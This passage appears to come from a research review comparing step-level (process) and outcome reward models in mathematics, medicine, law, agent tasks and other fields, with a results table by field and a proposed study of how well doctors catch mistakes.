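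The closest controlled evidence comes from mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues found slightly fewer wrong steps in solutions chosen by a process reward model than in those chosen by an outcome reward model. *MedPRMBench* measures how well graders locate mistakes in medical reasoning, but it has no matched comparison of models trained on step labels with models trained on outcome labels.

A direct test would give doctors the same set of AI-written assessments with known mistakes. One group would see step grades, another a critique of the whole answer, and a third neither. The researchers would count the mistakes each group caught and the sound steps it rejected, and measure how long it took. None of the studies described here ran such a test, in medicine or any other field.

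### Results by field

In the table, a comparison counts as controlled if researchers tried both kinds of grading with the same base model on the same tasks. In some of these comparisons, the two kinds of grading still differ in labelling cost or computing time.

| Field | Choosing among answers | Training a model | Finding faults for a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Step classifier beats outcome classifier; outcome critic slightly ahead of step critic | Little difference in Uesato and colleagues' study; small gain from steps in *Math-Shepherd* | Slightly fewer wrong steps with step grading; no test with readers |
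| Logic puzzles | No controlled comparison | No step reward worked; outcome rewards failed on price puzzles and had mixed results on logic | No controlled comparison |
| All 14 MMLU-Pro subjects | Outcome critic best; classifiers about equal | No controlled comparison | No controlled comparison |
| Medicine | Outcome critic ahead of step critic or level with it on MedQA | Step rewards raised accuracy in *FaithMed*; in the genetics study they improved the evidence but hardly changed accuracy | No controlled comparison |
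| Law | Outcome critic ahead or level on LEXam; step verifier slightly ahead in *LegalReasoner* | Small gains from grading the reasoning in LEGIT and *LexReward* | No controlled comparison |
| Research plans | No controlled comparison | No controlled comparison | No controlled comparison |
| Agent tasks | AgentPRM well ahead of an outcome reward model on two of three tests | Adding step signals gained 1 to 13 points with GiGPO and *ATTNSR* | No controlled comparison |
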